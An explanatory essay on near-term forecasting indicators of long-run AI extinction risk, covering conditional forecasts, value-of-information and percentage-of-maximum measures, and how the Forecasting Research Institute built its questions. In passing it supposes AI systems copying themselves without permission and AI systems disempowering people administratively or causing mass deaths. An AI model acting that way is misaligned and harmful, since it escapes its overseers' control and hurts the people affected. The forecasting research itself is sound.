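# Near-Term Indicators of Long-Run AI Risk: Finding Them, Measuring Them and Using Them

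## What near-term indicators of long-run AI risk are

A near-term indicator of long-run AI risk is a question about AI that will have a definite answer within a few years, and whose answer would change someone's estimate of the probability of a much later harm. In most of the research, that harm is human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Forecasters look for such indicators because they get no feedback on a forecast about 2100 until that year arrives or the disaster happens.

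Ordinary forecasting doesn't have this trouble. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such days she knows whether her 70% means anything. Nobody can build up that kind of record on human extinction. Nor does a good record on nearer events carry over very far: Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, write that when even the best forecasters of world politics look three to five years ahead, their results become hard to tell from random guessing. (Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran the research that identified those forecasters, so he has no obvious motive to understate their range.)

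With nothing to correct them, estimates have stayed far apart. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that AI experts in a 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put it at 0.38%, about one-eighth of the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, reports in its summary of another study, *Conditional Trees*, that the experts there averaged 17%. That is about 45 times the superforecasters' figure, but the comparison is between two different studies, and FRI describes the experts in the second as highly concerned about the risk.

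Some of the spread may come from how people express small probabilities. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experienced forecasters would be less prone to it.

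### The basic terms

Suppose a couple want to know whether the house they are about to buy will need new foundations within thirty years. That is their *ultimate question*, the long-run question they want answered. They can't wait thirty years to decide, but there is a crack in the cellar wall, and they can find out whether it widens by more than two millimetres before 1 June next year. The question about the crack is an *indicator* because it resolves earlier and its answer would change their estimate of how likely the house is to need new foundations. Its *resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no, including which gauge to use, who reads it, and what happens if someone plasters over the wall.

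Say the couple think the crack has a 20% chance of widening that much. They would put the chance of new foundations at 40% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The last two numbers are *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities for one event assuming that another has or hasn't happened. In the usual notation, P(U) is the probability of the ultimate question, P(c) is the probability of the indicator, and P(U|c) is the probability of the ultimate question if the indicator comes true.

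The ultimate question in *Conditional Trees* was whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. One of the study's indicators was a *warning shot*, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of worse to come. This indicator resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP for over a year, preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

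Without the thresholds, two people could watch the same events and still disagree about whether the indicator had occurred. Scoblic and Tetlock describe the standard as a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. A question about marrying a named person by this time next year passes this test, but "Will I fall in love?" does not.

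A conditional forecast doesn't imply that one event causes the other. The crack doesn't damage the foundations, because shifting soil causes both. With AI the relation is more complicated, because people would react to a warning shot. Will Aldred, commenting on FRI's summary, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after the warning shot described above. He wrote that such an event does suggest a more dangerous world, but that it could also frighten governments and companies into taking more care, and he found it far from obvious which effect would be larger. FRI replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each question, and that they may have expected this particular kind of event to provoke little useful response. P(U|c) combines both effects in one number, so two people who agree on how alarming an event would be can still revise their risk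 estimates in opposite directions when it happens.

### What makes an indicator usable

An indicator has to resolve while its answer can still help, and not all the questions in *Conditional Trees* do. Some resolve in 2030, others in 2050 or 2070. One of the 2070 questions is whether anyone will have built an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) that passes a set of tests for being safely aligned. The answer might be very informative, but it's of little use to someone choosing a policy this decade.

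Both answers also have to be plausible. If AI systems seized a nuclear arsenal next year, almost everyone would raise their estimate of the risk enormously. But this almost certainly won't happen, and because everybody expects that, their estimates will change very little when it doesn't. FRI therefore asked its interviewees for events they thought at least 10% likely, either outright or if an earlier event in their chain of reasoning had occurred.

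The last requirement is that the answer should bear on the ultimate question, and many well-known forecasting questions don't meet it. Forecasting platforms generally let their users choose what to forecast, and as FRI notes, the popular questions often matter more in themselves than as signs of anything else. FRI's sample of popular AI questions included the long-running bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor over whether a machine will pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. Someone could care who wins that bet and still hold the same view of extinction risk afterwards. To test an indicator, a forecaster can imagine each possible answer and check whether their estimate for the ultimate question would differ between them.

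### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of work on geopolitics. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable or what China intends, but nobody can score a forecast about either. The questions that forecasters can score tend to be small, such as what the yield on Spanish bonds will be. He proposed the question cluster, a set of small, resolvable questions that each help to answer the large one. For China's intentions, he suggested questions about clashes around contested islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending, among others.

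The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events might each have a local explanation and show nothing collectively. Tetlock conceded that this was possible and said a cluster of events could only shift the probabilities one way or the other. This seems right, but it leaves open how far each event should shift them. In answer to another participant, Tetlock suggested taking two rival views, estimating how likely each event would be under each view, and using the ratio. This is standard Bayesian reasoning. Its general form is the *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links related uncertain events and assigns them conditional probabilities. FRI's conditional trees are simplified Bayesian networks.

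The best-known version of the proposal is Scoblic and Tetlock's from 2020, which combined question clusters with scenario planning. They took four scenarios for China in 2050 from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and sketched a cluster of questions for one of them, "Triumphant China". The questions included whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. They wrote that a whole cluster of forecasts moving the same way might be a reason to rethink grand strategy, but that a rise from 10% to 20% in the island forecast shouldn't settle the debate.

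American intelligence agencies had kept lists of "indications and warnings", such as large troop movements, since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock thought clusters would improve on these lists because exact wording leaves analysts less room to see what they already expect, and because the forecasts can shift before any of the events happens.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version the same year. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) broke three scenarios for US–China relations and the AI industry in 2025 into measurable quantities and had a crowd forecast each one. They compared the crowd's forecasts with a projection of the historical trend. For US–China trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below trend. But the combined score for a set of quantities depended on how they chose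 to weight each one. Weighting four measures of US–China tension equally gave a score of 0.6, while an illustrative alternative in the brief gave 0.8. The method did not include an estimate of how much a given result would change anyone's mind about the scenario. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's later *Issue Decomposition* guide (2022), which grew out of the same project, also relies on managers and subject experts to judge how to recombine the parts.

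People who study AI mostly used the word "indicator" to mean a data series that could be extended into the future, such as the computing power used in training. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) use it that way in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They polled 15 experts, 12 of whom stayed to the end, on what research the field needed. Among the highest priorities were how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved and how to make forecasts useful for action. Other researchers drew up long lists of possible warning signs, from AI systems that copy themselves without permission to breaks in the trend of hardware prices. These lists record what their compilers find worrying, but they don't yet include how much each item should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

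### The 2022 tournament and the people who answer the questions

The push to measure this came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, some of them experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology and the rest superforecasters (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). They forecast dangers to humanity over the coming century, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading one another. By the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI.

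Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as ideal Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on topics where no result could embarrass them. Participants gave more mundane explanations. One doubted that written comment threads were adequate for the task, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

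The two groups agreed on some questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100. One commenter also quotes the report as noting "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the forecasters most and least worried about AI. If both sides expect much the same things in the near term, events will not show which side forecasts better (FRI has since found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk). The two sides may still draw different conclusions from the same event, but finding that out requires asking for conditional forecasts, as FRI's later studies did.

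Most of the evidence on indicators comes from FRI, where Tetlock is chief scientist, and from a fairly small circle of respondents. The superforecasters earned their name in tournaments on world politics. Tetlock reported in 2015 that they could forecast events 400 days away about as well as ordinary participants could at 80 days, but 400 days is still far short of 2100. Eight superforecasters supplied the forecasts that rank the questions in *Conditional Trees*. The experts are people who work on AI or on existential risk, and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. In FRI's tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

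Every expert in *Conditional Trees* was highly concerned and every superforecaster was relatively sceptical, so a difference between the groups could reflect forecasting skill, professional knowledge or starting opinions. FRI says those experts overlap substantially with the "concerned" side in its follow-up study of the AI disagreement, so agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it would be with new respondents.

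### Why the average update must be zero

These studies report small expected updates. This does not mean that forecasters expect their estimates to rise slightly, because a coherent forecaster can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, calls this principle *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

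P(U) = P(U|c) × P(c) + P(U|not c) × P(not c)

Today's estimate is the average of the estimates a person would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried next year has a reason to be more worried now.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at 3%. She gives a certain warning shot a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and would raise her extinction estimate to 12% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 2%, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 3%.

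| Answer in 2030 | Chance | New estimate | Change | Change × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 12% | +9 points | +0.9 |
| No | 90% | 2% | −1 point | −0.9 |

A warning shot can count as evidence of danger only if its absence counts, more weakly, as reassurance. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trials that Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both a wicked life and a virtuous one were taken as proof of guilt. An observer of AI would make the same mistake by treating alarming behaviour as a sign of danger and its absence as an equally good sign that the systems were hiding something. Either reading might be defensible on its own, but alarming behaviour and its absence can't both raise her estimate of the risk.

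The principle still allows her to predict which way her estimate will probably move. She has a 90% chance of becoming slightly less worried, balanced by a 10% chance of becoming much more worried. The *expected update* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, which here is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. An indicator that gave her no information about the risk would have an expected update of zero, and so would one whose result she already knew for certain.

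## How to measure what an indicator would tell you

The forecaster in the last example expected her estimate to move by 1.8 percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 40% might consider that a small change, but someone who put it at 0.1% could never expect to move that far. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to compare dozens of questions across people whose estimates differed a hundredfold, so it needed a measure that accounts for the starting point. Building that measure takes several steps of ordinary probability.

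### Three forecasts and a fourth

Respondents usually give three numbers: P(U), P(c) and P(U|c). What they should believe if the indicator does not come true follows from the averaging rule:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c))

For the forecaster at 3%, this is (3% − 10% × 12%) / 90%, or 2%.

A probability can't be negative, so P(c) × P(U|c) can't be larger than P(U). That puts a ceiling on the update:

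P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

Her estimate can rise to 30% at most. An event with a 10% chance can multiply anyone's estimate by ten at most, and an event with a 50% chance can at most double it. The same limit applies to how often a sceptic can expect to raise his estimate sharply. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. He can allow at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. People can easily break the limit without noticing, especially with small numbers, so the survey software checked every answer and asked respondents to revise any that broke it.

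The averaging rule holds only if P(U|c) includes everything the event would reveal about the danger, not just how much the event itself would add to it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the follow-up study of worried and sceptical forecasters, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their wording allowed either reading. They think, based on the participants' written reasons, that most answered in the broader sense.

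### Turning an update into a score

The measure starts from a common way of grading forecasts. A *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Using base-10 logarithms, the forecaster at 3% scores −0.0132 if humanity survives and −1.523 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores zero, so these are penalties, and the penalty she expects on average is

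0.97 × 0.0132 + 0.03 × 1.523 = 0.0585

This average is the *entropy* of U, written H(U), a standard measure of uncertainty. It is close to zero for someone who is nearly sure either way and highest for someone at 50%.

Now suppose the warning shot happens and she moves to 12%. If 12% is the right estimate given what she now knows, she would do worse by sticking to 3%. How much worse, on average, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the new estimate and the old one:

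KL(yes) = P(U|c) × log[P(U|c) / P(U)] + (1 − P(U|c)) × log[(1 − P(U|c)) / (1 − P(U))]

With her numbers this is 0.12 × log 4 + 0.88 × log(0.88/0.97), or about 0.035. The same formula with P(U|not c) in place of P(U|c) gives KL(no). Value of information (VOI) is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(yes) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(no)

| Answer | Chance | New estimate | KL divergence | Entropy afterwards |
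|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 10% | 12% | 0.03503 | 0.15935 |
| No warning shot | 90% | 2% | 0.00084 | 0.04258 |
| Weighted average | | 3% | 0.00426 | 0.05426 |

Her entropy today is 0.05852, and she expects it to be 0.05426 after learning the answer. The difference is 0.00426, which is the VOI. The expected drop in entropy always equals the VOI. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so each KL term splits into a part that depends on the new estimate and a part that depends on the old one. Averaged over both answers, the new-estimate parts add up to the penalty she would still expect after learning the answer. The old-estimate parts add up to today's penalty, because her new estimates average out to her old one.

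The general name for this quantity is the *mutual information* of the indicator and the ultimate question. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post about work done with Rajashree Agrawal, describes it as how far the probabilities of the four combinations of the two events are from what they would be if the events were unrelated. The distance is zero if the events are unrelated.

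A footnote in *Conditional Trees* mistakenly equates the KL divergence on the "yes" branch alone with a fall in entropy. Entropy has to fall only on average over both answers. In the table, the warning shot has by far the larger divergence, yet it nearly triples her entropy, so she would have learned a great deal and become much less certain.

The most informative indicator imaginable is the answer to U itself. It would leave no entropy at all, so its VOI is H(U). Dividing by that maximum gives the percentage of maximum:

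POM = VOI / H(U)

Her POM is 0.00426 / 0.05852, or 7.3%. (The base of the logarithm cancels out.) McCaslin and colleagues interpret POM as the fraction of a person's uncertainty about U that the answer is expected to remove. Her figure may seem low for an event that would quadruple her estimate because POM compares the answer with knowing U for certain, and because she has a 90% chance of getting the less informative answer.

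Rosenberg and colleagues publish an example that can be used to check the formula. Someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, gives an indicator a 35% chance of coming true, and would raise the chance of catastrophe to 28% if it did. The fourth forecast, the chance of catastrophe if the indicator doesn't come true, is then 15.7%. The formula gives a VOI of 0.0045 and a POM of 2.08%, which both match the published figures.

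These measures assume that a respondent's forecasts are consistent with one another. *voivod*, the Institute's code package for the measures, has one function for respondents who gave three forecasts and another for those who also gave P(U|not c), and the four forecasts may be inconsistent. The conditional forecasting post recommends keeping the inconsistency, on the grounds that an indicator must be informative if thinking about it changed your mind. This seems reasonable for helping people work out what they believe, but less so for choosing which indicators to watch. Suppose a respondent puts P(U) at 10%, then considers an indicator and says 13% whichever way it turns out. Waiting for the answer would be worthless to her, yet the formula gives a POM of 1.4%.

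### The respondent at 25%

One of the eight superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* had a POM of 25% for a single question. It was about the warning shot described earlier, which McCaslin and colleagues call "administrative disempowerment". This respondent put P(U) at 0.1% and P(c) at 0.5%, and would go to 10% if the event happened. The calculation runs:

- P(U|not c) = (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% = 0.05025%
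- KL(yes) = 0.1 × log 100 + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.999) = 0.1592
- KL(no) = 0.000066
- VOI = 0.005 × 0.1592 + 0.995 × 0.000066 = 0.00086
- H(U) = 0.00343
- POM = 0.00086 / 0.00343 = 25%

So the formula reproduces the reported figure. About 92% of the VOI comes from an event that the respondent gave a 1 in 200 chance of happening.

The other superforecasters gave the event an average probability of 18%, 36 times this respondent's estimate. Suppose the respondent had agreed with them, and would have doubled the extinction estimate, from 0.1% to 0.2%, if the event happened. POM would fall to about 1.2%, even though the event is much likelier and a doubling isn't a trivial update. With the event at 18%, P(U|c) can't exceed 0.56%, which would mean that extinction was impossible without the event. Even that would give a POM of only 22%. Sceptics can't get a very high POM from an event they consider fairly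 likely, however good the question is.

The 25% depends on the event being both rare and close to decisive, and on a probability that is very hard to estimate. If the respondent had said 0.05% instead of 0.5%, POM would have been 2.3%. I doubt that anyone can tell a 1-in-200 chance from a 1-in-2,000 chance for an event with no precedent. McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the answer was a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was probably genuine.

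### Percentage points and multiples

The expected update from the previous section, the average absolute change in percentage points, is easier to grasp than a KL divergence. It also has a simple formula. The average of the upward moves must equal the average of the downward ones, so it is enough to work out one branch and double it:

Expected absolute change = 2 × P(c) × |P(U|c) − P(U)|

A crystal ball sets the maximum here too. It moves the estimate up to 100% with probability P(U), and otherwise down to zero. Upward and downward moves each contribute P(U) × (1 − P(U)) to the expected change, for a total of 2 × P(U) × (1 − P(U)). That is 32 percentage points for someone who starts at 20%, but only 0.2 points for someone who starts at 0.1%. A small expected change among sceptics is therefore poor evidence that the indicators are bad.

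Relative risk, P(U|c) / P(U), has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how likely the event is. Rosenberg and colleagues use it for what they call red flags. Their median sceptic would raise P(U) from 0.1% to 1.3%, a thirteenfold rise, if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, but gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance. The question ranks low on VOI because the event is so unlikely.

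The three measures can put the same people in quite different orders:

| Forecaster | P(U) | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Relative risk | Expected absolute change | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 25% respondent | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 100 | 0.10 points | 25% |
| Same person, event likelier, risk doubles | 0.1% | 18% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.04 points | 1.2% |
| Forecaster at 3% | 3% | 10% | 12% | 4 | 1.8 points | 7.3% |
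| Forecaster at 20% | 20% | 35% | 28% | 1.4 | 5.6 points | 2.1% |

The forecaster at 20% has the lowest relative risk and the highest expected change in points. From the first row to the second, the expected change falls by less than two-thirds while POM falls by 95%, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to a rare, very large update.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, and many of their participants were making updates near zero. Whether that is the right choice depends on what the measure is for. VOI is best for predicting extinction as accurately as possible, with POM for comparing people whose starting probabilities differ. Expected absolute change is better for estimating how much the headline probability will move before 2030, and relative risk for planning for an event that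 may well never happen. None of them measures decision value, which also depends on what choices the person has.

### Why averages can mislead

Putting the group averages from the published summaries into the formula can greatly overstate the mean POM. For the administrative disempowerment question, the experts' average inputs were a P(U) of 17%, a P(c) of 37% and a relative risk of 1.9. These imply that P(U) would rise to 32% if the warning shot occurred and fall to 8% if it didn't, which gives a POM of about 10%. The mean of the experts' individual POMs was 1.26%.

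Nobody made an arithmetical error. McCaslin and colleagues calculated POM for each person and then averaged, and they warn in a footnote that the averaged updates can "tell a quite different story". An invented pair of forecasters shows how the difference arises:

| | P(U) | P(c) | Relative risk | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 5% | 3 | 2.5% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 70% | 1.1 | 0.4% |
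| Mean of the two POMs | | | | 1.5% |
| POM from their average inputs | 10% | 37.5% | 2.05 | 11% |

The last row describes a person who thinks the event is fairly likely and also thinks it would double the risk. Neither forecaster believes both things. The coherence limit makes the combination harder to hold, since someone who gives an event a 70% chance can't raise their estimate by more than 43% when it happens. Big multiples therefore tend to come from people who think the event unlikely, and averaging attaches those multiples to other people's higher probabilities. (The first row isn't far-fetched. One real expert gave the administrative disempowerment question a 5% chance and a relative risk of 3.)

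No coherent forecaster could hold the superforecasters' average inputs for the same question, which were a P(U) of 0.25%, a P(c) of 16% and a relative risk of 13.4. With a P(c) of 16%, the relative risk can't exceed 6.25. Applying the formula for the fourth forecast to these averages gives a chance of extinction without the warning shot of about −0.3%. This happens because the average includes the 25% respondent's hundredfold update alongside those of seven people who mostly wouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

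Averaging across forecasters can make a question look less informative than it is, as well as more. Some superforecasters would have updated on a question about declining charity, corruption and autocracy, so their mean POM was 0.26%. Their mean relative risk was still 1.0, the same as if no one would have updated, because updates in opposite directions cancel out in that average.

Calculating POM person by person avoids these problems but still requires choosing how to summarise a group. The 25% respondent accounts for most of the superforecasters' mean of 3.55% on administrative disempowerment; the other seven average about half a percent. If that person had said 0.05% for P(c), the group mean would have been around 0.7%, and the question would have dropped from first among those resolving by 2030 to about fourth. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean on the grounds that, in such a small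 sample, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in the wider population. That's possible, but with eight people we can't tell whether this one does.

They also report a version that dampens the effect by measuring how many standard deviations each question falls above or below a respondent's own average. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly use medians, which one person can't drag upwards, but a median can be zero for a question that a third of the group would find very informative. I would want to see the individual answers before relying on either summary.

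### Measuring whether a disagreement would shrink

An indicator can be informative to two people and do nothing for the disagreement between them. Value of discrimination (VOD) is meant to capture this. It starts with a measure of how far apart they are: how much the first would gain in log score by adopting the second's estimate if the second were right, plus the reverse. That is a KL divergence taken in both directions, and it simplifies to

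Disagreement = (difference in probability) × (difference in log odds)

where the log odds are log[p / (1 − p)]. VOD is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the indicator resolves. If it is positive, the indicator is a convergent crux, and the two should end up closer together. If it is negative, the crux is divergent.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI):

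| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(AGI) | 99% | 1% | |
| P(doom) today | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| P(doom) if AGI | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| P(doom) if no AGI | 60% | 0.4% | 1.53 |

The method weights the two outcomes by a single probability of AGI, calculated from the geometric mean of Alice's and Bob's odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the mean is even odds, or 50%. The expected disagreement is therefore half of 1.53, and VOD is about 0.52, or roughly 40% of their initial disagreement.

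A positive VOD doesn't mean that both people expect to converge, because neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50%. Alice thinks AGI is nearly certain, so she expects Bob to come to agree with her almost completely. Bob expects no AGI, in which case his estimate falls to 0.4% while Alice's stays at 60%, and they end up further apart than they are now.

When two people differ on P(c), each can also calculate how much they expect the other to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues do this for their two groups by combining one group's updates with the other group's probability for the indicator, and suggest that a large mismatch is an opportunity for a bet. The 25% respondent from *Conditional Trees* would be a good candidate for such a bet, because anyone who accepts the other superforecasters' 18% should expect the respondent to learn about 33 times as much from the question as the respondent expects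 to.

Now suppose two people agree about the indicator. Both give it a 20% chance, and both would double their estimate if it came true. The first starts at 20% and would go to 40% after a yes or 15% after a no. The second starts at 2% and would go to 4% or 1.5%. Their POMs are 5.5% and 2.2%, so each of them would learn something. The gap between them is 18 points today and would be 36 points after a yes or 13.5 after a no. Weighted by the 20% and 80% chances of those outcomes, the expected gap is still 18 points. VOD is slightly negative, at −0.006.

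The gap stays the same here for a general reason. Each person's future estimates must average to today's estimate, so if both people use the same weights, the difference between their estimates must average to today's difference. The expected gap in points can grow if the two would swap places after one of the answers, but it can't shrink. The same limit applies to the logarithmic version, where VOD is never above zero for coherent forecasters who agree on P(c). An indicator can therefore be a convergent crux only for people who disagree about how likely it is.

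This makes the agreement on short-run indicators in the 2022 tournament look less encouraging. Where the most and least worried forecasters really do give the same probabilities, both sides might learn a good deal from the outcomes, but their own forecasts give neither side reason to expect that the outcomes will bring their views closer together.

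## How to find candidate indicators and turn them into questions

These measures can only rank questions that someone has already thought of. Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tried out a method for coming up with questions, which McCaslin and colleagues describe in enough detail for other organisations to copy. Interviewers ask experts which events would change their minds about the risk, writers turn the answers into forecasting questions, and forecasters then make conditional forecasts that show which questions matter most to them.

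### The interviews

The team interviewed 24 people individually for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. After an introduction of ten minutes or less, the interviewer asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Most had thought about the subject for a long time but had spent less time putting a number on it, and many hesitated. One would say only that the chance was between 0.1% and 50%.

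The interviewer and interviewee spent most of the hour finding events. By default, the interviewer asked for a plausible path towards extinction, with a stronger sign of danger at each of three dates. If the interviewee's opening estimate was extremely high, the interviewer might ask for reassuring signs instead. The dates were originally 2030, 2050 and 2070, to match the 2022 tournament. These didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so the team began letting interviewees choose their own dates.

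For each date, the interviewee brainstormed possible events, picked one, described it more fully, and estimated the chance of extinction if it happened. The 10% minimum could apply to an event's probability given the previous event on the path, so a tree could include some very unlikely events. Three events in a row, each with a 10% chance given the one before, have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all happening.

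FRI offered $1,000 to interviewees whose interviews led to one of the "highest value" questions. The interviewers didn't explain how they would judge value, and FRI had not yet devised POM, the measure it later used to rank the questions, so interviewees could not have tailored their answers to POM.

The team had hoped to include people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress, as well as people who put the risk above and below 10%. It found experts by snowball sampling, starting with recommendations from its funders and its own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. FRI chose three superforecasters with estimates below 10% to partly offset this skew.

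McCaslin and colleagues say they didn't need a representative sample because they were testing a method. This is fair, but other people may want to use the questions as well as the method, and most of the questions came from people who were already alarmed. Experts who think the risk is tiny might watch for different events.

### From a worry to resolution criteria

The experts had limited time and little practice at writing forecasting questions, so the interviewers didn't try to get precise wording from them. Eight people at FRI, including the three interviewers, wrote the questions afterwards. One person drafted several versions of each question, the others criticised them, and whoever had conducted the interview had the final say.

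The writers tried to stay close to the expert's idea while making sure the question could be resolved. They also changed thresholds, or dropped conditions, that made one answer too likely. One expert had proposed AI systems buying more than $1 million of goods or services a year on their own. The writers presumably thought this almost certain to happen by 2030, because their version sets much higher thresholds, such as AI handling at least 40% of the purchasing at a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Another expert's event was that the heads of safety at four AI organisations would put the chance of extinction at 95% if someone trained an AGI with existing techniques. The writers made a yes more likely by requiring only a median answer above 50%.

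The administrative disempowerment question shows the whole process. It began with an expert who imagined a warning shot in which "lots of people are locked out of control of their own destiny" by AI in some important area of administration, for instance by being put on a blacklist. In this scenario, the harm is significant and the response is inadequate.

Nobody could score a forecast on that, because it doesn't say how many people are "lots" or which areas count. The finished question resolves as yes if AI systems do any one of five things in some country by 2030:

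| What AI systems restrict | Threshold | Figure supplied for reference |
|---|---|---|
| Financial assets | 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Voting in a national election | 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
| Travel and movement | More than 3% of residents for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016 |
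| Internet access | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Housing or employment | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

Most of the thresholds are well above the reference figures. Three per cent of Americans, for example, is nearly 10 million people, more than a hundred times the number on the No Fly List. But any one of the five events is enough, so the question is more likely to resolve yes. The average forecast was 16% among the superforecasters and 37% among the experts, so the writers avoided a question with an obvious answer.

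The threshold for financial assets is easier to reach than it looks. If each of those 800,000 British accounts belonged to a different person, the banks had already frozen the accounts of about 1.2% of the population. Those freezes wouldn't have counted, because AI systems have to do the freezing and the accounts have to stay frozen for a year. But a country whose banks automated their fraud checks and handled appeals slowly might meet the criteria. This would be miserable for the customers, but it doesn't seem like a reason to worry much more about extinction.

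The finished question also omits the expert's final condition, that the response is inadequate. The minimum durations preserve only a little of it, since a government could prevent a yes by fixing the problem within weeks. After that, the question can resolve yes whatever the response. This matters for Will Aldred's objection that a warning shot might frighten people into taking more care. The expert who proposed the event had ruled that out, but the experts who later forecast on the question had to guess how people would respond.

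The wording may have affected their answers. In its reply to Aldred, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested this as one explanation for the different result in its other study. That study asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills large numbers of people or does great damage. Its concerned participants, many of whom were also experts in this study, said such events would lower their estimates of the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

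Another question in the set, about whether AI systems will cause more than a million deaths by 2050, does include the inadequate response. It requires a panel of experts to find that the world's reaction has reduced the chance of a repeat within three years by less than 10%. This is closer to what the expert had in mind, but someone has to convene the panel, and forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event.

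Many of the other questions rely on judges too. One expert's event was that creating an extinction-level virus is physically possible and that small groups have the technology to do it. The question asks whether, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists think such a pathogen will probably be possible within 70 years, and whether at least 30% think it could probably be made for under $5 million in that time. This replaces what small groups can do in 2030 with what specialists in 2030 expect to be possible by about 2100. Another event used Joe Carlsmith's definition of advanced, strategically aware AI, and its question resolves as yes if Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists.

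### Cutting 75 questions to 13

The interviews yielded 75 questions, many of them overlapping. A careful forecast takes about 20 minutes, so forecasting all 75 carefully would have taken each person 25 hours. Eight sceptical superforecasters therefore first spent about a minute on each question, estimating P(c) and P(U|c).

The experts had been willing to give interviews but were much less willing to rate questions, so FRI used five proxies. These were teammates or collaborators with extensive experience talking to concerned experts. The proxies picked and ranked their top ten questions for each of three periods, and gave quick forecasts only for those questions.

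Thirteen questions went on to the longer survey: 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. From the interview questions, FRI chose some that each group seemed to find informative and some that seemed likely to affect the disagreement between the groups. It also drew two at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half, as a check on the filter.

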